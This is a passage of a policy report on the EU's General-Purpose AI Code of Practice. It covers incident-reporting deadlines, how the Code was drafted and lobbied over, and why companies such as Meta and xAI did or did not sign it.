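The AI Office gets the report without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires, and must keep it confidential. The public may see much less, because signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and can remove commercially sensitive information. The company decides, at least initially, whether and how far publication is necessary.

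### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 requires a company to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing its management of systemic risk, managing the risk, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and assuring the board that the arrangements work. A company is presumed to have met the measure on allocating these responsibilities if it adopts the following structure, suited to its risks. A board committee or independent body oversees the work. Senior executives, such as the head of research, are responsible for managing the risks. A separate executive, who does not run research or product development, supports and monitors them, and someone such as the head of internal audit provides the assurance. This presumption applies only to that measure and is separate from the Act's presumption of conformity.

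The commitment also covers resources and a "healthy risk culture". The Code lists not retaliating against whistleblowers as an example of such a culture rather than as a firm requirement, though EU whistleblower law applies anyway.

On 28 October 2026, almost three months after enforcement began, the EU's Publications Office released the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The report explains how to interpret Commitment 8 and what providers should do first. It concentrates on the four responsibilities, which most need clarification, and offers a detailed checklist. Although the Code is voluntary, the report interprets it much as a lawyer would interpret a statute, by examining the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also applies general principles of EU law, including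 *effet utile*, which holds that a rule should be read so that it achieves its purpose. The Code's open wording may therefore gradually acquire a body of interpretation like that of a law.

### Serious incidents

The Act requires signatories to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines for these reports. The deadlines run from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, even indirectly. They also apply when the signatory suspects with "reasonable likelihood" that its model contributed to the harm.

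| Result of the incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Suppose that on 16 November 2026, hackers use Alder's model to write malware that permanently destroys control equipment at an electricity network, and the police tell Alder the next day. Alder must send the AI Office an initial report by 19 November. The report, which is not an admission of wrongdoing, must include the dates of the attack, the harm, the known chain of events and Alder's planned response.

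Until Alder resolves the incident, it sends an update at least every four weeks, the first by 17 December. If it resolves the incident on 15 January 2027, its final report is due 60 days later, by 16 March, and must include a root cause analysis. An incident counts as resolved once Alder has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to deal with related risks, so Alder has some influence over when the 60 days begin. Alder must also reconsider whether its original case for releasing the model still holds, and it keeps the records for at least five years.

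### Does the Code exceed the Act?

A company that objects to the Code can argue that it adds duties the legislators never imposed. This argument is stronger for some measures than for others.

Outside evaluation is the clearest support for the claim that the Code goes beyond the Act. Article 55, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, requires providers to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but does not mention independent evaluators. Supporters of the Code can reply that outside testing is now part of the state of the art, so a company that relied only on its own staff might fall short of the Act anyway. That is a reasonable defence of outside testing before release, but the same wording gives weaker support for requiring free access for outside researchers afterwards.

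The promise not to proceed with an unacceptable model adds less to the law in practice than it appears to. Article 55 requires providers only to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but that duty would mean little if a company could decide that a risk was unacceptable and release the model anyway. The company also defines what is acceptable, so the Code turns the duty into a procedure without imposing a stricter limit on risk.

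The incident deadlines mostly make the Act more precise, and they may even protect signatories. Without them, the AI Office could argue that taking 15 days to report a serious injury was an undue delay. The exception is the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches, which seems to go further than the Act. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers the theft of a model's parameters only if it leads to certain kinds of harm. The Code also seems to go further in prescribing how a board should organise its work, which Article 55 does not address.

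### Does it ask too little?

Other critics have the opposite complaint. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the Code as a compromise between those who wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers and those who wanted equal attention to harms such as violations of fundamental rights. It points out that the four compulsory risks barely mention fundamental rights except under harmful manipulation. The Act's definition of systemic risk names these rights explicitly. A signatory must still consider them in its wider search, but if it concludes that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk, it can leave discrimination out of the rest of the cycle. The critics are right that the Code gives more weight to some parts of the Act's definition than to others.

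CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the safety chapter as a minimum standard for testing and securing advanced models. A minimum is useful only if someone can tell whether a company has met it, which is difficult even for biological risk, a risk every signatory must assess. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that providers have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate, document and report this risk. They use different methods, baselines and formats, so the AI Office has trouble comparing their results. Article 55 of the Act calls for "standardised protocols", so the Code arguably falls short of the Act on this point, although those protocols have yet to be written.

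GovAI also finds that companies less consistently consider trusted access programmes, which give selected users a model under special conditions that can change its biological risk. The AI Office has limited insight into how companies respond to worrying results. GovAI's nine recommendations include a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with biological work, and a named response for each capability threshold. The second would give Alder and its competitor less freedom to decide what each tier triggers, though each company could still choose where to set its tiers.

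Stricter wording would still apply only to companies that sign the Code. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies the Code as the most detailed set of model-level rules in its sample, but companies that refuse to sign have not promised to use outside evaluators or to report within two days. Companies could adopt some of GovAI's recommendations on their own, while others would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

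## Who wrote the Code, and what changed between drafts?

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code between September 2024 and July 2025. The AI Office organised the work, and companies, campaigners, academics and governments commented on the drafts. Several provisions became weaker from one draft to the next, often in ways AI companies had asked for, though it is much harder to show that those requests caused the changes.

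### The 2023 proposal for self-regulation

The European Parliament wanted the AI Act to include binding rules for foundation models, then the usual name for large models that other companies can build on. On 18 November 2023, in the last weeks of negotiation over the Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a non-paper (an informal document for discussion) opposing this plan. *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead.

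The three governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself, so the law should regulate applications. Developers of foundation models would only have to provide a model card, a document covering matters such as the model's size, intended use, limits and safety tests. An AI governance body could check the cards. There would be no penalties at first. If developers repeatedly broke the codes during an observation period and did not correct the breaches, the EU could analyse what had gone wrong and then set up sanctions. The governments also opposed a "two-tier approach" to foundation models.

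A Parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023). A few days earlier, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, had suggested moving the rules from the Act to later implementing acts as a possible way to break the deadlock. But he added that "delegating is not the desired scenario", according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

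The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, after a 36-hour session. The three governments lost on binding duties, fines, and a stricter tier for models with systemic risk, all of which are in the Act. But the negotiators left the detail to a code, and the Act's initial year without fines slightly resembles the proposed observation period. That year ended on a fixed date, though, whether or not anyone had broken the rules.

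Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, is more critical of these negotiations. Its paper *Byte by byte*, published in November 2023 before the deal, concluded that large technology companies had "largely succeeded" in keeping requirements for foundation models out of the law. The Act does contain such requirements. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation with the German group LobbyControl, made the more defensible claim that the deal weakened the binding duties and left important protections for fundamental rights and copyright to a voluntary code.

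There was also a practical case for a code. Soder and Prović (2025) explain in *From Code to Compliance* that detailed rules in a statute can be obsolete before they apply, while vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply. European standards bodies would normally fill in the detail, but they work too slowly to have met the Act's deadline.

### Thirteen experts and four working groups

The AI Office chose five chairs and eight vice-chairs. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) lists the selection criteria as expertise, experience, independence (including having no financial interests), and gender and geographic balance. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert led the working group on transparency and copyright, and Matthias Samwald led the group on risk assessment. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical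 safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the group on governance.

The number of participants is usually given as 1,000. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, more than 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest, and the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. These organisations answered surveys and attended working group meetings. Model providers could do both and also had their own workshops with the chairs. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mentions one such workshop on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out.

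| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | A public consultation closes with 427 submissions, and the Commission appoints the experts |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft, which draws 354 survey responses |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, which draws 336 survey responses |
| March 2025 | Third draft |
| 2 May 2025 | The target date passes without a final text |
| 3 July 2025 | Participants see an overview of the final text at a closing meeting |
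| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |

The chairs had only five weeks between the first and second drafts, and participants had to comment on the second over the Christmas holidays, by 15 January. The chairs warned that if a passage had not changed, "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet". They also blamed a lack of time for much of the missing detail. Comparing the drafts can therefore suggest decisions that nobody had made.

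The final text came ten weeks late. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of 'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice'* describes the drafting at that point as beset by criticism and by intense lobbying from large technology companies.

### How the chairs described their task

The chairs said they were "principally guided by the provisions in the AI Act" in deciding what the Code should cover. The AI Office gave them legal advice. They also applied the EU's proportionality test, which requires a measure to be suitable for its purpose, necessary to achieve it, and not excessively burdensome. Smaller companies were to have simpler ways to comply.

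Other principles supported a stricter text. Measures had to be specific enough for companies to know what to do, and hard to circumvent. The chairs wanted tougher measures for higher risks and for uncertain risks of severe harm. They acknowledged a trade-off between precise requirements and the freedom to adapt as the technology changed. They assumed that only a few companies would have models with systemic risk. If that proved wrong, they might have to add more tiers and concentrate on the most dangerous models.

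Companies and Members of the European Parliament both complained that the drafts departed from the Act, and both could be right about different provisions. Companies objected to added duties that legislators had never agreed to, while the Members objected that the drafts removed duties they had agreed to.

### The performance indicators

The second draft had three layers: general commitments, measures explaining how to meet them, and key performance indicators (KPIs) that were meant to track whether a company had done so. In the chairs' example, a signatory whose model had a certain capability would put certain safeguards in place, and KPIs would track them. The chairs called the draft's KPIs "preliminary" and expected the final Code to contain more detailed ones.

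Three months later the chairs had changed their minds about KPIs. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, "does not include KPIs and instead sharpened the reporting Commitments". The chairs added that readers should not expect KPIs in the final version either.

*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper on the second draft, filed in the German parliament's lobby register, says that the KPIs "set perverse incentives" and would distract companies from "real model safety". This shows that someone in the industry wanted the indicators changed, but not why the chairs removed them. The chairs said they wanted the third draft to be simpler and more streamlined. They also worried about measures that companies could satisfy on paper without becoming safer, which is a good reason to distrust numerical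 targets.

Still, the AI Office lost a possible way of comparing companies. GovAI found in 2026 that providers report biological risk in ways that are hard to compare, the sort of problem that good indicators might have reduced. The chairs never finished these indicators, so no one can know whether they would have been good.

The number of commitments also fell, from 21 in the second draft to 18 in the third and 12 in the final Code. The count is a poor measure of how demanding the Code is, because the drafters could merge two commitments without dropping anything.

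### Discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights

The dispute over fundamental rights was about which risks every signatory must assess. In the second draft, the chairs separated "systemic risks", which companies had to assess and mitigate, from "additional risks for consideration", and listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks. In the third draft, they moved discrimination to a list of "other types of risk for potential consideration".

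Google and Microsoft had both asked for this. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained confidential papers that the companies had sent to EU member states, and found the request worded identically in both companies' papers. The group infers that the companies coordinated. That is very likely, though they may instead have both copied the wording from someone else, such as a trade association. The group's conclusion that the "tech giants got their way" is weaker, because the third draft did give them what they wanted, but the papers do not show that they persuaded the chairs.

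The chairs could also have reached this result from the Act. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the third draft required companies to check for discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee the risk and it was "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. The second condition comes almost directly from the Act's definition of systemic risk, and discrimination arguably fails it because much weaker models can discriminate too. But that definition also names fundamental rights, so the chairs did not have to read it so narrowly.

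In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including Benifei, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports their complaint that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary". They said "this was never the intention" of the negotiators and asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary. "Entirely voluntary" seems too strong if companies still had to assess foreseeable risks that met the test. But Corporate Europe Observatory also quotes Dinah van der Geest of the human rights organisation Article 19, who pointed out that the companies themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

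The final text moved part of the way back by widening the search for risks, but it did not return discrimination to the compulsory list. Benifei claimed some credit for the provisions on fundamental rights, so the companies were not alone in lobbying for a change that was later made.

### Copyright

Copyright caused the most trouble. In a paper obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, the employers' federation BusinessEurope called it the "make or break" chapter. A source at an AI governance non-profit told the Observatory that industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

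The early drafts called for "copyright due diligence" on datasets that a developer acquires from someone else. Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures would "reverse the burden of proof" by making them demonstrate that they had complied. The unsigned industry paper proposed making the due diligence subject to "reasonable efforts". Under the third draft, signatories would instead "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about a dataset. The final Code has no such measure, and its copyright chapter has five measures, down from six in the third draft.

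Similarly, a prohibition on "copyright infringing uses of the model" became a promise to "make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risks" of infringing output. The final Code restored part of the prohibition through the signatories' terms of use.

Industry asked for "reasonable efforts", and the next draft used the phrase. This is the closest match between a lobbying document and the Code. It may reflect industry influence, but the phrase is common in contracts, and most lawyers looking for a softer promise would think of it. The chairs' own proportionality test also favoured softer wording.

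Rightsholders thought the chairs had conceded far too much. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council complained that companies had used authors' work without asking, "and now we have to prove they used it". The Council's honorary president, Nina George, said that without a list of titles used in training, authors could not file complaints or check whether companies had respected their opt-outs. Open Future, a non-profit, warned that the third draft did not cover downloading pirated books. The final Code's promise to skip known piracy websites addresses only part of that problem, because it applies only to crawling.

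### Outside evaluation and public reporting

"External risk assessment" was one of the second draft's 21 commitments. The unsigned industry paper objected that compulsory third-party assessment would expose companies' intellectual property and create bottlenecks. In the final Code, outside evaluation has no commitment of its own but is still required by default. Soder and Prović describe it as required "under specific circumstances", which makes it sound rarer than it is. An exception for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator addresses the complaint about bottlenecks.

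Whistleblower protection shrank more clearly. It had its own commitment in the second draft, but the final text mostly refers to the EU's whistleblower directive. Soder and Prović note that the directive probably would not protect staff outside the EU, such as those in the United States, where most leading developers are based. None of the lobbying papers described above shows who wanted this change.

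The second draft also had a separate commitment on "public transparency". The industry paper called such requirements excessive and a security risk. The final Code has only the limited promise to publish summaries. A group of MEPs alleged that some of the material on public transparency had disappeared at the last minute, along with stronger provisions on risk assessment and mitigation. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they asked why the Commission had not consulted the Parliament about such significant changes when most providers "reportedly received the full text of the final draft".

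### Who could speak to the drafters

If providers did see the final text early, they had an advantage at the most important moment. Other participants saw only an overview at the closing meeting on 3 July, according to Tech Policy Press. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) had made much the same allegation ten days before the Code was published. Paul Nemitz is a former Commission director and may well have had good sources, but the article does not name them.

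The evidence about the earlier stages is better. The chairs listed the provider workshops among the main features of the process. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that fifteen US companies received invitations, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, and that US companies made up nearly half of the reported list. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend. Sources told the Observatory that the AI Office had promised to share the minutes but had not done so.

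Everyone else had only large online meetings. Participants submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. They could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or comment in a chat. Pfister Fetz asked for a list of participants, did not get one, and wrote down names from the screen to find possible allies. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible, according to van der Geest.

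Corporate Europe Observatory is a campaign group, and it relied partly on anonymous interviews. The Commission denied that technology companies had more access than others. But nobody disputes that separate workshops were held for providers, and these almost certainly gave them more access. There was a reasonable argument for holding the workshops, since providers know how they train and test their models and would have to carry out the measures. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. That was true of the number of organisations, but not of time with the chairs.

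Some participants left the process, including Reporters Without Borders, which denounced the "exorbitant weight of industry", according to *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025). Others feared that their presence would legitimize a bad text, but stayed because they thought it would be even weaker without them.

The AI Office also hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies. Wavestone had won a contract to help French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, and Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells services based on generative AI. Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained about these ties to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Insiders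 said that the contractors prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. A biased summary could have influenced the drafters, but the campaigners gave no example of one. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, thought that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest, though they might be a political problem.

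The providers' most important advantage may have been that they could refuse to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some in the EU had made the signatures of large companies "the currency of the Code's success", which let companies dilute the text by threatening not to sign. This explanation doesn't require any secret meetings, because the chairs knew that a strict voluntary code would achieve little without signatories.

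### Pressure from Washington

The US government objected publicly and privately. Vice President JD Vance warned at a Paris summit in February 2025 that EU regulation could "kill" AI. In April, the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission and several European governments a letter arguing against adopting the Code as drafted. Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025) reported the letter in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*, and a Commission spokesman confirmed that the Commission had received it.

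Everything else publicly known about the letter comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by The Star as *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025), the US government called the Code excessively burdensome and wanted the EU to suspend the phased introduction of the whole Act until it had dealt with American concerns. The EU did not suspend it before the Code came out. The letter arrived after the third draft, so it cannot explain why that draft dropped the KPIs or changed the provisions on discrimination and copyright. It could have influenced the final text, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

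### Reactions to the final text

Few people were content with the result. Benifei said that providers had "obtained important concessions, so there's no excuse not to uphold the Code". Boniface de Champris of CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, still found it too prescriptive. He acknowledged that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures, but thought the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse for companies since the third draft. The German digital industry association Bitkom (2025) was more positive and judged the text simpler and closer to the Act than the early drafts. EU officials denied that industry pressure had weakened the Code, according to Dawn.

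Virkkunen recommended the Code to companies as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". Critics make nearly the same point as a complaint. Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, argue that large technology companies have become co-producers of the rules that govern them. They base this mainly on a close reading of the Act, the Code and an earlier set of EU ethics guidelines, so their study is better evidence of how the EU divides responsibility than of who changed a particular sentence.

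Energy disclosure remained in dispute after the drafting ended. The Act requires providers to document how much energy they used to develop a model, and the unsigned industry paper had called detailed disclosure of this disproportionate. In October 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the Ombudsman that the Code exempts signatories from this requirement when energy data are missing (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*).

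The Commission had told Lagodinsky that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, not amend it to match the Act. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in February 2026 and asked the Commission to explain this position, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. If the Commission is right about its powers, the experts had the final say on each measure, and neither the Parliament nor the Commission could correct one without a revision of the Code. In that case, access to the experts during those ten months mattered even more than the campaigners supposed.

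## Which companies signed, which refused, and why?

Most of the leading Western AI developers signed the Code within a month of its publication. Meta refused, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and no major Chinese developer has appeared on the Commission's list of signatories. The list shrank from 26 full signatories in August 2025 to 21 in September 2026, but none of the companies no longer listed is a leading developer.

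### How the list changed

Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported the first signatures on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply. The table compares the European Commission's list from that week with its list of September 2026.

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| On both lists (18) | Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Amazon, Anthropic, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, OpenAI, Pleias, ServiceNow, Writer |
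| Only on the 2026 list (3) | AI Studio Delta, Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA |
| Only on the 2025 list (8) | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, Re-AuditIA, Virtuo Turing |
| One chapter only, on both lists | xAI |

By 17 April 2026, the European Commission had added Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image generators, and LINAGORA, a French software company, to its list of signatories, bringing the total to 28. The name "re-inventa" had replaced "Re-AuditIA", possibly because the company had changed its name. By 1 August 2026, the day before enforcement began, the Commission had added AI Studio Delta and no longer listed eight of the others.

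The Commission's page gives no reason for the disappearances. The companies may have withdrawn, as signatories can at any time, or stopped letting the Commission publish their names. Some may never have had a general-purpose model, since the Commission allows a "potential future provider" to sign. The timing suggests that someone tidied up the list before enforcement, but is consistent with all three explanations.

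### Which signatories build the most advanced models?

The number of signatories is a bad measure of how many companies have promised to test for dangerous capabilities. The Safety and Security chapter matters mainly to providers of models with systemic risk, and the Commission's list does not identify which signatories are in this group. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI almost certainly are. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral probably are too, but companies often keep the amount of computation used in training secret, so outsiders cannot always check which companies' models have crossed the threshold for systemic risk.

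By that estimate, six of the 21 full signatories have to carry out the safety chapter's measures. IBM and Cohere are hard to classify because both train large language models for businesses. Most of the others are much smaller developers, or companies that do more than build AI models, such as the Italian telecoms operator Fastweb and the business-software company ServiceNow. For them, signing mostly means documenting their models and having a copyright policy.

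A company can sign the safety chapter even if it has no systemic-risk model and no plan to build one. The European Commission then expects it to specify which of its models will follow the measures. The public list does not show which companies have done this, so "full signatory" can describe a company that tests whether its models can help with biological weapons or one that will never have to run such tests.

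Eight companies left, almost a third of the original signatories, but probably none of them had to hire outside evaluators. Meta's refusal kept only one company off the list, but Meta is one of the few other Western companies that train models on this scale.

### Meta's refusal

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He said the Code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Foo, 2025, *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*). He predicted that this "over-reach" would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe" and hold back European companies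 that build on them.

Kaplan did not name any provisions. The complaint about scope has some basis, since parts of the safety chapter, such as the promise to give outside researchers free access after release, seem to go further than Article 55. The complaint about legal uncertainty is weaker, because a company that refuses to sign has to satisfy the Act's even vaguer terms without a set of measures that the Commission has already judged adequate. Many of the Code's terms are vague too, and a signatory may have to argue with the AI Office about what they mean.

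Kaplan also cited a letter from more than 40 large European businesses. According to ITPro's *Meta isn't playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*, the companies calling for a two-year delay included Airbus, BNP Paribas and TotalEnergies. They wanted to "Stop the Clock" on the AI Act, which Meta could not delay by refusing to sign a voluntary code. Meta's duties under the Act began two weeks after Kaplan's post.

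Meta has not changed its position on the Code and was missing from the September 2026 list of signatories. In *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, Bertuzzi (2026) still described it as the "notable exception" among leading Western developers. Meta can still sign, because the European Commission only asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025 and set no deadline.

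Yet Meta has signed another code under the same Act, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content, which covers the duty to mark and label AI-generated material. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, and the European Commission (2026) names Meta among the prominent AI companies that committed to its section for providers. So Meta does not object to every voluntary code that helps companies comply with the AI Act. It may find labelling less burdensome than the General-Purpose AI Code's requirements on training data and outside evaluation, but it has not publicly explained why it signed one code and not the other.

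### xAI's partial signature

xAI chose the chapter with ten commitments and rejected the two chapters with one commitment each, so it was probably not trying to minimise its workload. In a statement on 31 July 2025, the company said that it "supports AI safety" but that other parts contained requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It called the copyright provisions "clearly (an) over-reach", according to Shah (2025), in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*.

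The statement mentions both the Act and the Code, and it is unclear which one xAI blames for harming innovation. If xAI meant the Act, opting out of two chapters of the Code achieves little.

xAI must show by alternative adequate means that its documentation and copyright policy satisfy the Act, because it rejected the two chapters that cover them. It could still copy most of the Code's measures and replace only the ones it dislikes. Its partial signature would then mainly let it avoid endorsing particular copyright rules, such as the one on skipping piracy websites.

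xAI's decision to opt out of the transparency chapter is harder to understand, since much of that chapter covers information the Act already requires. xAI may have objected to the deadlines or the level of detail, but it did not say so in the statement Shah reported.

MLex's *AI model providers told they can opt out* reported that the Commission had confirmed beforehand that companies could adhere to parts of the Code. Even so, no other company is listed as signing just one chapter in the published lists.

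### Chinese developers and other absentees

Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Tencent do not appear on any of the Commission's lists of signatories between August 2025 and September 2026. Their absence is weaker evidence than Meta's announcement, because the Commission names only signatories that agree to be named. But a company that signed secretly would give up the reputational benefit, so these developers have very probably not signed.

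The Act also applies to Chinese developers when they offer models in the EU, but the Code may be less useful to them. Several publish their models' parameters, and any that qualify for the Act's open-source exemption have little reason to sign the Transparency chapter. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a Chinese developer of such a model is in the same legal position as Meta.

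Apple and Nvidia, which both develop their own models, are also absent from the list. Their duties under the Act depend on which models they place on the EU market and how. The list names only signatories, so it doesn't show how many companies with duties under the Act have not signed the Code.

### What the signatories said

Mistral was the first leading developer to commit to the Code, and OpenAI was the second, on 11 July 2025, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Code had come out a day earlier. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI made its signature conditional on the AI Board's approval of the text. The condition was sensible because OpenAI could not have relied on a Code that failed its adequacy assessment.

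Much of OpenAI's announcement is about business. The company says EU member states are among its top markets and promotes data centres, education projects and partnerships with governments. It complains that regulation has too often taken "the limelight" in Europe and asks for compliance to be as simple as possible for start-ups. It also presents the Code as reinforcing work it already did, such as its 2023 Preparedness Framework, a policy for managing severe risks from its models.

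Anthropic likewise connects the Code to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. These statements suggest why the two companies signed so readily. A developer that already has such a policy gives up much less by promising a Safety and Security Framework than one starting from nothing.

Anthropic mainly asked for flexibility. It argued that good rules must change with the technology, and it had revised its own policy several times in nearly two years, for example to clarify which attackers its security standard covered. It also wanted the Frontier Model Forum to help establish common safety practices and evaluation standards. The Forum is an industry body that Anthropic founded with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, though Anthropic calls it a third-party organisation. The signatories would therefore have considerable influence over the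 practices by which the AI Office judges them.

Of the companies that signed, Google had the clearest reservations. Its *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* acknowledges that the Code moved closer to "Europe's innovation and economic goals" during drafting, but the company still worried about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. The worry about trade secrets seems somewhat exaggerated, given how much the Code lets signatories keep from the public. It is unclear what Google meant by approvals, since the AI Office does not approve models before release, though the Code's tests and reports could delay a release.

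Microsoft said less. On the day Meta refused, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would probably sign but still needed "to read the documents". The only positive reason Smith gives in Foo's report is that the AI Office dealt directly with industry, which is closer to praise for the regulator than for the code.

Mistral's reasons are the least clear. ITPro reported that Mistral had raised concerns about the legislation's impact, but the quotation it gives begins with the same words as a sentence in OpenAI's announcement. ITPro seems to have mixed up the two companies, so the quotation should not count as evidence of Mistral's views.

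Google, xAI and Meta all complained that the Code or the Act went too far, yet Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed one chapter and Meta signed none of it. Dislike of the rules therefore cannot alone explain who refused. The companies must also have given different weight to the consequences of not signing.

### Comparing the costs

Providers must meet the Act's duties whether or not they sign the Code. Signing may require measures a provider would not otherwise have taken, and it leaves less freedom to argue for different ones. The provider has to weigh these drawbacks against the work of proving compliance alone, the risk of closer scrutiny, and any harm to its reputation or sales if it refuses.

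Suppose that signing the Code would require Cedar, the invented company that refused, to spend an extra €5 million a year, mostly on outside evaluators. Without signing, it spends €2 million a year on its gap analysis and on answering the AI Office's extra questions. Refusing therefore leaves Cedar €3 million a year better off, unless it also loses contracts that would have earned it more than that. If Cedar already used outside evaluators, the Code might add only €1 million a year, and Cedar would be better off signing even if no customer cared whether it did.

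The actual compliance costs are unknown, and the two sides disagreed about whether signing or refusing was more burdensome. The Commission promised signatories less administrative work. But CCIA Europe, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, argued that without improvements to the text "signatories remain at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories", according to Agence Europe. CCIA Europe has an interest in a weaker Code, but its claim is plausible for a company that would have to change its practices substantially. Signatories also send their Framework and Model Reports to the AI Office without a formal request, which gives a potential investigator evidence that non-signatories can withhold for longer.

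The main threat to companies that refuse to sign is closer scrutiny. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The strength of this threat depends on the AI Office's capacity to carry it out. In August 2026, Bertuzzi described the EU's resources as limited and noted that it competes with private companies for AI specialists. If the Office can examine only a few companies closely, it may choose those with the most dangerous models, whether or not they signed.

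American companies also had to consider the US administration. Bertuzzi reported that it accused the Commission of forcing them to sign. A company that refused could hope for the administration's support in a later dispute. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi of the "danger" that the administration would treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. At least eight American companies still signed the whole Code, so the hope of support was evidently not decisive for most of them.

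Customers may have had more influence. Enza Iannopollo of the research firm Forrester said in ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* that the new rules would affect how any company using generative AI checks its suppliers. A bank that buys access to a model will probably want to know how the developer complies with the AI Act. A signatory can point to a document that the Commission has assessed, while a non-signatory has to explain its own arrangements to each customer that asks.

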